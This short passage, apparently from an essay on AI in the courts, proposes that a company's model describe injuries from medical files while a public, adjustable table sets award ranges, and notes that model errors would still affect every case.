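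A court system could use a company's software and still control the size of awards. The company's model would read the medical file and describe the injury, and a public table would convert the description into a range of awards. Legislators or judges could then change the amounts without the company's permission, but an error in how the model described injuries would still affect every case.
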